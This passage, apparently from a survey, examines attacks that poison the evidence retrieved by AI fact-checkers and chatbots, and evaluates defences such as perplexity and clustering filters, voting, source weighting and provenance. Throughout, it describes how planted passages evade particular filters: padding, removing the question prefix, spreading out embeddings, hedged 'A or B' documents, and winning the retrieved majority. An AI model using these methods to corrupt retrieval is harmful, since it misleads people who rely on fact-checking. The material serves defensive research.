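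A better test is to remove the suspect pages and ask again. GDI did this with Claude, using a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result suggests that the listed sites were not the only source of the errors, perhaps because other pages carried the same claims. NewsGuard makes a similar point about Pravda, whose articles are copies of material available elsewhere.

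The opposite test is to add a page and see whether the answers change. Guerra and colleagues did this with their artificial data voids. The false text existed nowhere else, so it must have reached the answers from their pages. The experiment doesn't show how often Pravda articles change answers about real events, where other reporting and the model's training also affect the answers.

Repeating the field tests won't necessarily show whether chatbots have improved in general, because companies respond to the tests. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Better results on the same questions could reflect these corrections more than any general improvement.

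The tests also don't measure how many people receive false answers. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. Alyukov and colleagues also think few users ask such specific questions about obscure claims, but they had no usage data to check this. They want AI companies to publish aggregated figures on how people use chatbots.

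## Filtering out suspect evidence before the verdict

A fact-checker can inspect retrieved passages for poisoned evidence before they reach the verifier and affect the verdict. Filters look for traces of how an attacker produced the text, because they can't simply discard false passages when working out what is false is the fact-checker's whole task.

A filter can miss poisoned passages or discard genuine ones. The second error gets less attention, even though a filter could stop every attack by discarding everything. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning and found that 12 did not report how often the defence removed genuine text.

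### Odd wording

A common filter measures *perplexity*, or how badly a language model predicts a text. For a passage of *N* words, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\Bigr)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter discards passages above a threshold.

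Perplexity filtering works against attacks that change a passage word by word until it ranks high, because the result tends to be gibberish. *MIRAGE* (2025) reports a median log-perplexity of nearly 5 for one such method, compared with about 1 for ordinary documents. But the fluent text from its own attack also scored about 1. Kumar and Sahaym set a threshold meant to discard only the strangest 1% of honest passages, and it missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages. The same filter caught 94% of the passages they generated from PoisonedRAG's template for a medical collection, so a filter that works on one set of poisoned passages may fail on another.

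Honest text can also be odd enough to have high perplexity. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), honest passages from the dataset Natural Questions had a mean perplexity of 29 and a standard deviation of 101, so at least one must have scored in the hundreds. Lists of names, tables and badly scanned pages are likely candidates. The poisoned passages had a mean of 12 and varied very little.

### Machine authorship

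A text detector estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. Machine text is often more predictable than human text, so a crude detector can reverse the usual perplexity filter and discard passages with low scores instead of high ones. Among the financial texts in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the poisoned passages had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the honest ones 20.1. Discarding the low scores would have caught many of the fakes, but the paper warns that it would also have removed the most reliable honest passages.

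A language model can also filter the evidence. *MIRAGE* used GPT-4o mini to separate poisoned biomedical documents from ordinary ones, but the model classified poisoned text as safe when it was written in the style of the ordinary documents.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show whether a page is true. Reporters use language models to translate and tidy up accurate articles, which the detector would discard. It would keep a lie that a person wrote, and probably also a genuine article in which an attacker had changed one date. Machine authorship is a poor reason to delete a page, though it might still be a useful reason to check it more closely.

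### TrustRAG and tight clusters

Other filters compare the retrieved passages with each other. An attacker who plants five passages for one claim usually generates them with the same model and for the same purpose, so their embeddings lie close together. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use this in the first stage of their defence. An algorithm called k-means divides the retrieved passages into two groups, and the filter removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. A check on shared wording is meant to protect honest passages that have landed in a group with a single poisoned one. (In the second stage, a language model compares what is left with its own knowledge.)

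Zhou and colleagues tested the first stage on Natural Questions, using Llama 3.1 and retrieving five passages per question. With three planted passages, this stage cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 3%. With one, the rate fell only from 73% to 50%, because a single passage can't form a cluster.

With five planted passages, the filter removed nearly everything, but the model still answered 67% of questions correctly. It was answering from memory, as the same model scored 70% with no documents at all, and memory is little help in checking claims about recent news.

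*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events, so the model could not fall back on its own knowledge. Without any attack, the filter discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. The losses were much smaller in Zhou and colleagues' own tests on unpoisoned evidence, where the filter discarded between 12% and 33% of the documents, depending on the dataset and embedding model. Kumar and Sahaym measured a loss of 24% of legitimate passages, and *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also found that TrustRAG flags many harmless texts.

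The filter is most likely to remove honest passages when they agree with each other. If four newspapers rewrite the same agency report, their articles will form a tight cluster, even though they would normally be useful evidence. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a similar filter that first deletes near-identical copies. When near-identical copies of correct passages were added, accuracy stayed at 90%, but the share of honest evidence removed rose from 11% to 27%, mostly because the filter deleted the copies. When the extra passages were paraphrases, the filter removed 36% of the honest evidence and accuracy fell to 72%.

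An attacker can also spread out the poisoned passages. Jiao and colleagues simulated an attacker who could see how the filter reacted and pick the five least clustered passages from 15 candidates. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% when the attacker only split the passages into two groups. Without the filter, both attacks succeeded about three times in four, so the filter still stopped most of them. For Fact2Fiction, which varies its passages by writing them for different questions, He and colleagues found that clustering cut the success rate on DEFAME from 42.4% to 26.0%.

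### RAGDefender and dense groups

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes RAGDefender, which is also based on the idea that poisoned passages form a dense group, set apart from the rest. RAGDefender first estimates how many passages are poisoned, then which ones.

For simple factual questions, the defence divides the passages into two clusters and finds the five most prominent words in the whole set. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate of the number of poisoned passages. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller one. It then lists the most similar pairs of passages, scores each passage by how often it appears in those pairs and how similar the pairs are, and removes the highest-scoring passages.

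With 20 planted passages and five genuine ones per question, RAGDefender detected 94% of the planted ones and cut the attack's success rate against Gemini from 89% to 2%. It estimated that there were 21.4 planted passages on average, so it must also have discarded two or three of the genuine ones. This mattered little because only one of the five contained the answer, and the other four were irrelevant and presumably not much like each other.

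In fact-checking, honest reports about a claim tend to repeat its names and central terms, which can lead RAGDefender to estimate that most of the passages are poisoned. Since neither cluster can be empty, this version of the method also removes at least one passage every time, even without an attack. On question-answering data, however, the losses were small. Kim and colleagues saw accuracy fall by at most two points without an attack, and Kumar and Sahaym found that the method removed 6% of honest passages.

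Even when an attacker made the planted passages less alike, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 15%. However, Kim and colleagues warn that results may be inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages.

### Filters that recognise a particular attack

Some filters may have done well because the test attacks were easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG puts the target question at the start of every passage, which genuine articles seldom do. In at least eight of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, the poisoned text contained the question word for word. In five others, it had another giveaway, such as repeated text or unusual length.

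Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt a filter called RAGuard, which compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and checks how closely the passage matches the question. It missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's passages, which begin with the question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the front and changed nothing else, the filter missed 76%, although the retriever still returned 93% of the passages.

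TrustRAG's clustering stage had a similar weakness on medical text. It caught every poisoned passage at first, but missed 83% after Kumar and Sahaym padded them with meaningless filler to match the length of genuine ones. A perplexity filter still caught the padded text, so this padding would not get an attacker past both filters.

### Poisoned evidence for training a fact-checker

Qazi and colleagues tested TrustRAG and RAGDefender on fluent passages written to produce a particular wrong verdict. Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, wrote five sentences for each training claim in RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, more than 58,000 sentences in all.

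The invented sentences supported false claims and contradicted true ones. For claims with a mixed label, they pushed towards one extreme, so that "half true" would become plainly true or plainly false. The five sentences for each claim used different tactics. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations towards sick pay for contractors. One sentence against it cited an outside authority, another offered a different explanation for the workers' benefits, and a third said there was no record of any appeal.

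On LIAR-RAW, poisoned sentences made up 7.4% of the evidence store. But with the larger of two embedding models, they made up 17% of the retrieved sentences when the system retrieved three per claim, 25% when it retrieved five and 35% when it retrieved ten. The relative loss in F1 rose from 24% to 40% to 47%. Retrieving more evidence increased the loss here because a disproportionate share of the additional sentences was poisoned.

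The attack did much less damage on RAWFC, which fits with that dataset's coarser three-label scale. Qazi and colleagues also argue that the attack's success on LIAR-RAW is more striking because the larger store gives the poisoned sentences more competition. But the competition per claim was weaker on LIAR-RAW, because both datasets got five poisoned sentences per claim, while LIAR-RAW has about 62 genuine sentences for each training claim and RAWFC has about 154.

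Since the evidence for the test claims was clean, the harm came from what the classifier had learned. In its training data, the claims were labelled correctly, but the evidence confidently supported the false ones and denied the true ones. The classifier could have learned to ignore such evidence, or even to treat support as a sign that a claim was false and denial as a sign that it was true. Either habit would make it less accurate on clean evidence.

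### How GLAD scores a passage

Qazi and colleagues propose a defence called GLAD, which removes passages that fit badly with the rest of the evidence, whereas TrustRAG and RAGDefender remove passages that are too alike. The reasoning behind GLAD is that honest evidence about a claim shares facts and vocabulary, while a planted sentence has to resemble the claim but contradict the other evidence.

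GLAD calculates two scores. The first uses the embeddings that the retriever has already computed. The *coherence* of passage *i* among *k* retrieved passages is its average similarity to the others:

$$S_{\text{geo},i}=1-\text{coherence}_i,\quad\text{where}\quad\text{coherence}_i=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\text{sim}(i,j)}{k-1}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two passages. The geometric score *S*<sub>geo</sub> is high for a passage that is unlike the rest.

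The second score uses words. GLAD represents each passage by its words and two-word phrases, with more weight for rare ones, and sorts the passages into three clusters. It treats the largest as the honest one. The *lexical isolation* of a passage is

$$S_{\text{lex},i}=0.6\,d_i+0.4\left(1-\frac{n_i}{k}\right)$$

where *d* is the passage's distance from the centre of the largest cluster and *n* is the number of passages in its own cluster. GLAD rescales both scores so that the lowest in each set of passages becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them with equal weight:

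$$\text{suspicion}_i=0.5\,\tilde{S}_{\text{geo},i}+0.5\,\tilde{S}_{\text{lex},i}$$

Suppose a search about Sean Connery's letter to Apple returns five passages: three news reports that call the letter satire, one planted report that calls it real, and the original page from Scoopertino. The three news reports form one cluster, and the other two passages each form their own. The similarities and distances in this table are invented.

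| Passage | Coherence | Distance *d* | Geometric score, rescaled | Lexical score, rescaled | Suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News report 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| News report 2 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| News report 3 | 0.76 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Scoopertino page | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Planted report | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

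For the planted report, the geometric score before rescaling is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and the lexical score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.62. Each is the highest of its kind in the set. If the filter keeps three passages, it removes the planted report but also the Scoopertino page, the best evidence of where the letter came from. A primary source often reads differently from the news coverage of it, and GLAD cannot distinguish that difference from one introduced by an attacker.

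### Detection and recovery

In the experiments, the system retrieved 20 sentences per claim and filtered them down to ten. The table gives F1 averaged over five training runs and, in brackets, the share of poisoned sentences that each filter removed. Nomic and Qwen are the two embedding models.

| Dataset and retriever | Clean | Poisoned, no filter | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | Geometric score only | Lexical score only | GLAD |
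| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 (68%) | 0.507 (27%) | 0.549 (74%) | 0.517 (18%) | 0.570 (85%) |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 (72%) | 0.533 (29%) | 0.551 (78%) | 0.485 (17%) | 0.563 (86%) |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 (55%) | 0.151 (35%) | 0.198 (58%) | 0.158 (25%) | 0.236 (72%) |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 (54%) | 0.137 (38%) | 0.205 (57%) | 0.139 (27%) | 0.239 (70%) |

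GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the poisoned sentences, and RAGDefender removed 27% to 38%. Discarding ten of the 20 sentences at random would remove about half of the poisoned ones, so GLAD's advantage over chance is smaller than its detection rate suggests, especially on LIAR-RAW. RAGDefender did worse than chance, which makes sense if the unpoisoned sentences were the most alike, since it removes the sentences that most resemble each other.

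The comparison may not be quite fair to the two older filters, TrustRAG and RAGDefender. Qazi and colleagues describe TrustRAG as removing the smaller cluster, whereas Zhou and colleagues look for the tighter one. Qazi and colleagues also write that RAGDefender removes the most isolated sentences, but its published formula removes the most similar ones. The comparison also uses 20 passages, and Kim and colleagues expect trouble above 10.

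Qazi and colleagues measure the benefit of a filter by its *recovery*, the share of the lost F1 that it restores:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{F1_{\text{defended}}-F1_{\text{poisoned}}}{F1_{\text{clean}}-F1_{\text{poisoned}}}$$

For GLAD on LIAR-RAW with the Qwen retriever, this is (0.239 − 0.133) / (0.266 − 0.133), or about 80%. With the other retriever it is 73%.

A filter can catch more poisoned sentences than another and still recover less of the loss. In the last row of the table, the geometric score alone caught slightly more than TrustRAG (57% against 54%) but recovered less of the loss (54% against 70%). The detection rate counts every poisoned sentence equally, although some do more damage than others, and it doesn't count the honest sentences discarded with them. Suppose that seven of the 20 sentences are poisoned and the filter must keep ten. If it catches five of the poisoned ones,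 it also discards five of the 13 honest ones. Two of the ten sentences left are poisoned, and the most useful evidence may be gone.

On RAWFC, the recovery figures are too unstable to be very informative. The attack lowered F1 by only about 0.04, roughly as much as results vary between training runs. Dividing by such a small number gives a recovery of 139% for GLAD with one retriever and −116% for the lexical score alone with the other.

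On its own, the lexical score caught 17% to 27% of the poisoned sentences, so most of what it removed was genuine. Puzzlingly, adding it to the geometric score still raised detection by 8 to 14 percentage points. Qazi and colleagues call the two signals complementary. Perhaps word choice separates genuine from poisoned text only among sentences that already look out of place, but the study doesn't test this.

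### The cost on clean evidence and the missing tests

When nothing was poisoned, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, which is less than the variation between runs. Qazi and colleagues conclude that an operator could leave it on permanently. That seems right for these two datasets, and it is an advantage over TrustRAG's results on NeoQA. But the classifier's clean F1 on LIAR-RAW was only about 0.27, so its evidence wasn't helping it much, and losing some of that evidence may not have hurt its performance much. The result might not hold for a claim that depends on one document, as in the Scoopertino example.

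The larger gap is that the test evidence was always clean. GLAD helped train a better classifier from a contaminated store, which is useful to anyone building a fact-checker from web data. The study doesn't show that GLAD would protect a finished fact-checker when someone plants evidence about the claim it is checking. Most attacks on evidence, including PoisonedRAG and Fact2Fiction, pose this threat.

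All the poisoned text also came from one model with one set of instructions, and a stronger model might write sentences that blend in better. The attacker didn't know about GLAD. Qazi and colleagues suggest that an attacker who did could borrow vocabulary from the genuine evidence to lower the lexical score, and they call testing against such an attacker the most pressing next step.

### When most of the passages are poisoned

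GLAD's coherence score depends on honest passages being in the majority, or close to it. Suppose a search returns 20 passages, and the similarity is 0.8 between any two honest passages or any two poisoned ones, but 0.6 between an honest passage and a poisoned one. If five passages are poisoned, each of them has a coherence of (4 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.6) / 19 = 0.64, compared with 0.75 for each honest one, and GLAD's geometric score correctly picks out the five poisoned passages.

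With 15 poisoned passages, the two groups' scores swap, so the honest passages now score 0.64 and look like the outliers. A filter that keeps the ten most coherent passages discards all five honest ones and passes only poisoned ones to the verifier. The lexical score would fail in the same way, because GLAD treats the largest cluster as honest, and here that cluster would be the attacker's.

Poisoned passages can look more coherent than honest ones well before they make up half of the total, because they are often more alike. If the similarity among poisoned passages is 0.9, the similarity among honest ones is 0.7, and the similarity between the groups is still 0.6, six poisoned passages out of 20 are enough.

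Fact2Fiction would be far past that point, since about 65% of the passages DEFAME retrieved were poisoned even at a poison rate of 1% of the documents held for each claim. Removing the tight cluster works better then, while removing the outliers works better when there are a few planted sentences among many genuine ones. A defender looking at the retrieved passages doesn't know which situation applies, and an attacker can choose how many passages to plant.

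In a data void, a filter may have no genuine passages to compare the planted ones with. GLAD, as tested, would still pass on half of the passages it received, but TrustRAG can discard them all. A fact-checker that relies only on the filtered evidence would then answer "not enough information", which is the correct verdict for a claim supported only by planted text.

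## Limiting the influence of any one source

Filters can only remove the poisoned passages they recognise. Another group of defences limits how much the ones that still reach the verifier can change its verdict.

### Judging each passage alone

When a verifier reads ten passages together, one planted passage can change how it interprets the other nine, for example by giving reasons to reject them. To prevent this, the system can show the verifier one passage at a time and return the most common of the ten verdicts. A planted passage can then change only one of those verdicts.

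This gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes. Suppose the leading verdict has *n*₁ votes and the next has *n*₂. The worst an attacker can do with one replacement is to swap a passage that voted for the leader for one that votes for the runner-up. The leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After *p* replacements the lead is still at least *n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*p*, and the verdict cannot change as long as

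$$n_1-n_2>2p$$

If seven of ten passages about Sean Connery's letter lead to "refuted", two to "supported" and one to "not enough information", "refuted" leads by five votes. An attacker who replaces two passages can cut that lead to one (five votes against four), so the verdict stands. Replacing three can change the verdict to "supported", by five votes to four. The verdict would still stand if the attacker happened to replace the three passages that had not led to "refuted", but it is no longer guaranteed.

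The guarantee covers changes to the verdict, not its truth. If seven honest newspapers repeat the same mistake, voting protects the mistake.

Irrelevant passages also weaken voting. If six of ten passages say nothing about the claim, three refute it and one supports it, a plain count returns "not enough information". Leaving out the six gives a vote of three to one against the claim, but an attacker can then force a tie by replacing one refuting passage with a supporting one.

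### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a question-answering system called RobustRAG on this principle. Votes are easy to count when the answers come from a fixed list, but free-text answers can word the same answer differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent keywords.

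The main measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of questions for which the answer is correct and provably stays correct whatever the attacker writes. With ten Google results per question, one of them malicious, two small models reached a certified accuracy of 69% and 71% on multiple-choice questions, compared with an accuracy of 78% and 81% without an attack. On questions with short free-text answers, certified accuracy was 26% to 38%. Fact-checking is closer to the multiple-choice case, because verdicts come from a fixed list. The models are now obsolete and each test had only 100 questions, but the voting argument doesn't depend on the model.

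Real attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows for. On short-answer news questions, planted false passages succeeded 80% of the time against an undefended Mistral model and 15% of the time against the keyword version of RobustRAG. Its accuracy under that attack was 72%, higher than the certified 38%, because the certificate has to cover the worst text anyone could write. Certified accuracy was zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

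Voting was less effective in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which tested it against a newer attack. The attack success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding two defences at the retrieval stage lowered the rate to 21.3%, but answers took 11 times as long.

### Evidence that only makes sense together

Checking some claims requires reading two passages together. One page might reproduce Connery's letter from Scoopertino, while another explains that Scoopertino invents its Apple news but doesn't mention the letter. On its own, the first page supports the claim, and the second neither supports nor refutes it. A verifier can identify the letter as satire only if it reads both.

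RobustRAG can judge passages in small groups instead. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, judging passages in groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy on clean evidence. But grouping weakened the guarantee, because there are fewer votes and one poisoned passage can spoil a whole group. Ten unanimous passages can withstand four replacements when judged separately, but only one when judged in four groups.

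Xiang and colleagues leave questions that require combining several passages to future work, and suggest splitting them into simple questions with a separate vote on each. That would suit agentic fact-checkers, but each simple question would then need its own honest majority, and Fact2Fiction already concentrates its planted passages on the most important question.

### ReliabilityRAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. The language model first answers the question from each document alone. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The language model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

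The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained a planted command. The news questions are scored by accuracy and the biographies by a language model's rating out of 100.

| Defence | News, no attack | News, top document poisoned | News, last document poisoned | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, top document poisoned | Biographies, last document poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
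| None | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The biography results show the benefit of reading the sources together at the end. RobustRAG resisted the attack but lost 20 points even when there was no attack, while ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements. The extra steps increased the time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds on a Mistral model.

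The benefit would probably be smaller in fact-checking. If each separate answer is a verdict, "supported" contradicts "refuted", and the largest consistent set is the passages behind the most common verdict. The method then takes a vote and reads only the passages on the winning side together. In the Connery example, the Scoopertino page would produce the verdict "supported", and the system would discard it before reading it alongside the other passages, which could have explained it.

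The theoretical guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction detector rarely errs. With eight genuine documents, the detector must wrongly flag a contradiction between two genuine answers less than about 6% of the time, and with 40, less than about 1%. The detector used in the experiments gets roughly 9% of ordinary test pairs wrong and 30% of deliberately hard ones. Those figures include every kind of error, so they don't prove that the condition fails, but they suggest that any margin is small. The chance of success also approaches certainty only as the number of documents grows. In practice, the method tolerated more detector errors than the theorem allows. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the detector's decisions at random, a Mistral model still answered 62% to 64% of the news questions correctly.

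They also tested the system against an adaptive attacker. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the attacker can write a document that leads to the answer "A or B", which doesn't contradict the documents supporting A. In a version of the system that samples from 50 documents, a poisoned top-ranked document survived selection for 72% of questions with this trick, up from 61% without it. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually answered A when it read the documents together.

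A poisoned document in 50th place survived selection less than 1% of the time. Much of the protection therefore comes from trusting the search engine's ranking. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent decades making high positions difficult to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ReliabilityRAG, had refused to rely on rankings because attackers can influence them. Trusting the ranking seems reasonable for a popular question on Google, but it is a poor assumption for an evidence store that ranks passages by similarity to the claim, because planted passages tend to come first there.

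### Sources that may lie

Wang and colleagues apply the idea to whole sources instead of single passages. Computer scientists call a component *Byzantine* if it may fail in any way, including by sending false information, and they have long studied how a network can reach the right decision when a minority of its members are Byzantine. In Wang and colleagues' framework, SecureCollaRAG, the members are separate document collections, such as the records of different hospitals.

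Each source returns five documents per question. A central server links similar documents in a graph, and a neural network gives each document a credibility score from 0 to 1, based on its content, its links and its source's record. Documents with middling scores go to a language model that looks for violations of common sense, and the network then scores them again. The system discards documents below a threshold and updates each source's reliability:

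$$\text{new reliability}=\beta\times\text{old reliability}+(1-\beta)\times\text{average credibility of its latest documents}$$

where *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record changes.

The table shows attack success rates on DeepSeek-V3 when fewer than half of the sources are malicious. FilterRAG removes documents with an unusual density of keywords.

| Defence | Clinical notes, PoisonedRAG | Clinical notes, tampering | General questions, PoisonedRAG | General questions, tampering |
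| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.8% | 32.1% | 72.9% | 65.0% |
| RobustRAG | 80.1% | 38.4% | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| FilterRAG | 8.5% | 18.2% | 18.0% | 42.4% |
| SecureCollaRAG | 5.2% | 5.7% | 16.1% | 27.1% |

SecureCollaRAG did best in all four columns, though tampering still succeeded on more than a quarter of the general questions. The comparison is probably unfair to RobustRAG, because Wang and colleagues applied it to each source's documents separately, and a vote among documents from a single malicious source has no honest majority. SecureCollaRAG also had the advantage of training on documents altered by the same tampering method. None of the tests involved fact-checking.

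The mathematical guarantee is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the network can separate malicious from genuine documents, which is the hard part. If the network separates them by a margin *γ* except with probability *ε*, the risk of a wrong decision about a document is at most *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*e*^(−*γ*). Wang and colleagues justify the assumption with a plot in which PoisonedRAG's documents form a distinct cluster, but in their plot for the tampering attack, the altered documents are mixed in with the genuine ones.

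The framework also assumes that malicious sources act independently, but sources in a propaganda network coordinate. A source could also build a good record before it starts spreading disinformation. If *β* is 0.9, a source with a reliability of 0.9 that starts sending documents rated 0.1 stays above 0.5 for six more rounds. That may be long enough to spread a false story just before an election.

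### Giving some sources more weight

A plain vote counts passages from a newspaper and an anonymous blog equally, while a weighted vote counts each passage in proportion to the reliability of its source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) points out that weighting beats a plain vote only if the reliability ratings are good, and that producing them usually takes human fact-checkers. Some experiments avoid the problem by supplying the ratings. In one of its two settings, *ReliableRAG* (2026) gives every Wikipedia document a score of 10 and every planted one a score of 1. This is meant as an upper bound on what the method could achieve, since a real fact-checker doesn't know which documents were planted.

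*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores each passage by multiplying its similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source. Peer-reviewed papers get a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user-generated content 0.40 and unknown sources 0.35. The paper describes these weights as assumptions for health topics, not measurements.

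If these weights were votes, three established newspapers would have 2.25 votes between them. An attacker who could publish only on unknown websites would need seven pages to outvote them, compared with four in a plain vote. This is a useful but modest increase in work for an attacker with a language model.

The same ratings can disadvantage small outlets. A local newspaper missing from the list gets 0.35, less than an anonymous social media post. Lists of known outlets are likely to have more gaps outside English, and the missing outlet may be the one that matters, like the Turkish source in Mike Caulfield's example. A fairer system would investigate unknown sources instead of giving them a low score, but that takes time and often a person who reads the language.

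Ratings of whole websites are also crude, because one score for Facebook has to cover both a health ministry's official page and a stranger's rumour. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found Facebook among the ten most-cited sources for most of the chat assistants it tested.

Highly rated sources can be wrong too, and weighting makes their errors more damaging. Attackers can also use the weights to work out which accounts are worth stealing. Capping the weight of any one source would help, because even the most trusted newspaper could not then determine a verdict alone. However, the system would sometimes overrule the only newspaper to get the story right.

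### Counting origins instead of documents

Fifty websites that copy one report provide one piece of evidence. If three other outlets have investigated independently and disagree with the report, the copied story wins 50 to 3 when votes are counted by document but loses 3 to 1 when they are counted by origin. The voting guarantee still applies when counting by origin, with *p* now standing for the number of origins the attacker controls. Copying a page no longer adds votes, so the attacker has to make new sources look independent.

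Language models don't do this reliably by themselves. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave four models false claims with either one news report or three copies of it. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| What the model read | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
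| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies and a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Llama responded only to the number of outlets, while Phi-4 also responded to repetition. The note made little difference to either model. Gemini Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning, since it rejected every claim, including true ones. It therefore did worse than if it had counted the three copies as one report.

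*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models do discount exact repetitions. The two results may be compatible, because different outlet names can make copies look like separate reports. Rewording may have a similar effect. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which paraphrases of one argument outweighed distinct pieces of support. Telling a model about shared sources can also make it discount documents that are not copies, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). Having the software group the documents and pass on one from each group is therefore safer than asking the model to account for shared sources.

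Finding the groups is difficult. Software can match near-identical text, read agency credits and follow links back to an original, but a language model can rewrite one invented story 50 times with a different imaginary witness in each version. Grouping by owner would help against a network of sites whose ownership is known. *GPE* includes a graph that researchers could use to study this, which links 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers.

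*Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows from Islamic scholarship, which judges a report about the Prophet partly by the chain of people who passed it on. Its system counts two reports as corroboration only if their chains share no people, AI models or original sources. In a test on texts with different authors and publishers, it found corroboration in all 104 cases. The paper acknowledges that this result is weaker evidence without a test of whether the system also withholds credit when it should.

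### Signatures and page history

A publisher can digitally sign an article by computing a short code from the text and encrypting the code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the text is unchanged. If an attacker alters one date in a signed agency report, the check fails. Without such a check, a false source label can be enough to influence a model, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message even when nothing confirms the source.

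Signatures help less while most pages are unsigned, because an attacker can remove the signature from an altered article and make it look like any other unsigned page. A fact-checker that rejected all unsigned pages would exclude much of the web, especially smaller outlets.

Fact-checkers can also check a page's history. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, and web archives keep dated copies of many other pages. If someone adds a sentence about Damon Albarn's debut album the day before a claim about it starts to spread, a fact-checker can notice the timing or use the earlier version. But honest editors also add sentences when news breaks, and a patient attacker can plant text months ahead.

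Provenance gives better information for grouping and weighting sources, and it identifies someone to hold responsible, but neither method shows whether a text is true. A state broadcaster can sign a false report about biolabs, and the signature will correctly show that the broadcaster published it. An old page may have been wrong when it was first published.

### When the attacker has the majority

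Voting, consistent sets and Byzantine methods all need honest evidence to outnumber poisoned evidence, and so do newer methods. *PRA-RAG* (2026) held the attack success rate to 1% on one set of questions, but only 20% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. *RAGSentinel* (2026) assumes that there is an honest majority and estimates what it agrees on.

Attackers can break the assumption that most retrieved passages are genuine by poisoning a small share of the documents. Fact2Fiction poisoned only 1% of the documents held for each claim, yet supplied 64.8% of the passages that DEFAME retrieved. In a vote among ten such passages, six or seven would be the attacker's, and isolating the passages from one another would make the false verdict more secure. Xiang and colleagues note that in this situation even a person could not answer correctly from the passages alone.

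The limit on each source has to apply before the fact-checker counts votes. If the retriever accepts at most one passage per origin, an attacker who puts 66 documents on one website gets one vote. An attacker with 66 convincing websites still wins, as does anyone who fills a data void. A fact-checker could require at least three independent origins before it returns "supported" or "refuted", but it would then answer "not enough information" more often, including about true stories that only one reporter has covered.

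### Human review

A person can phone a document's supposed author or ask a hospital whether the document is real, which a verifier limited to retrieved text cannot do. Wei and colleagues call for human review that leaves a record others can audit.

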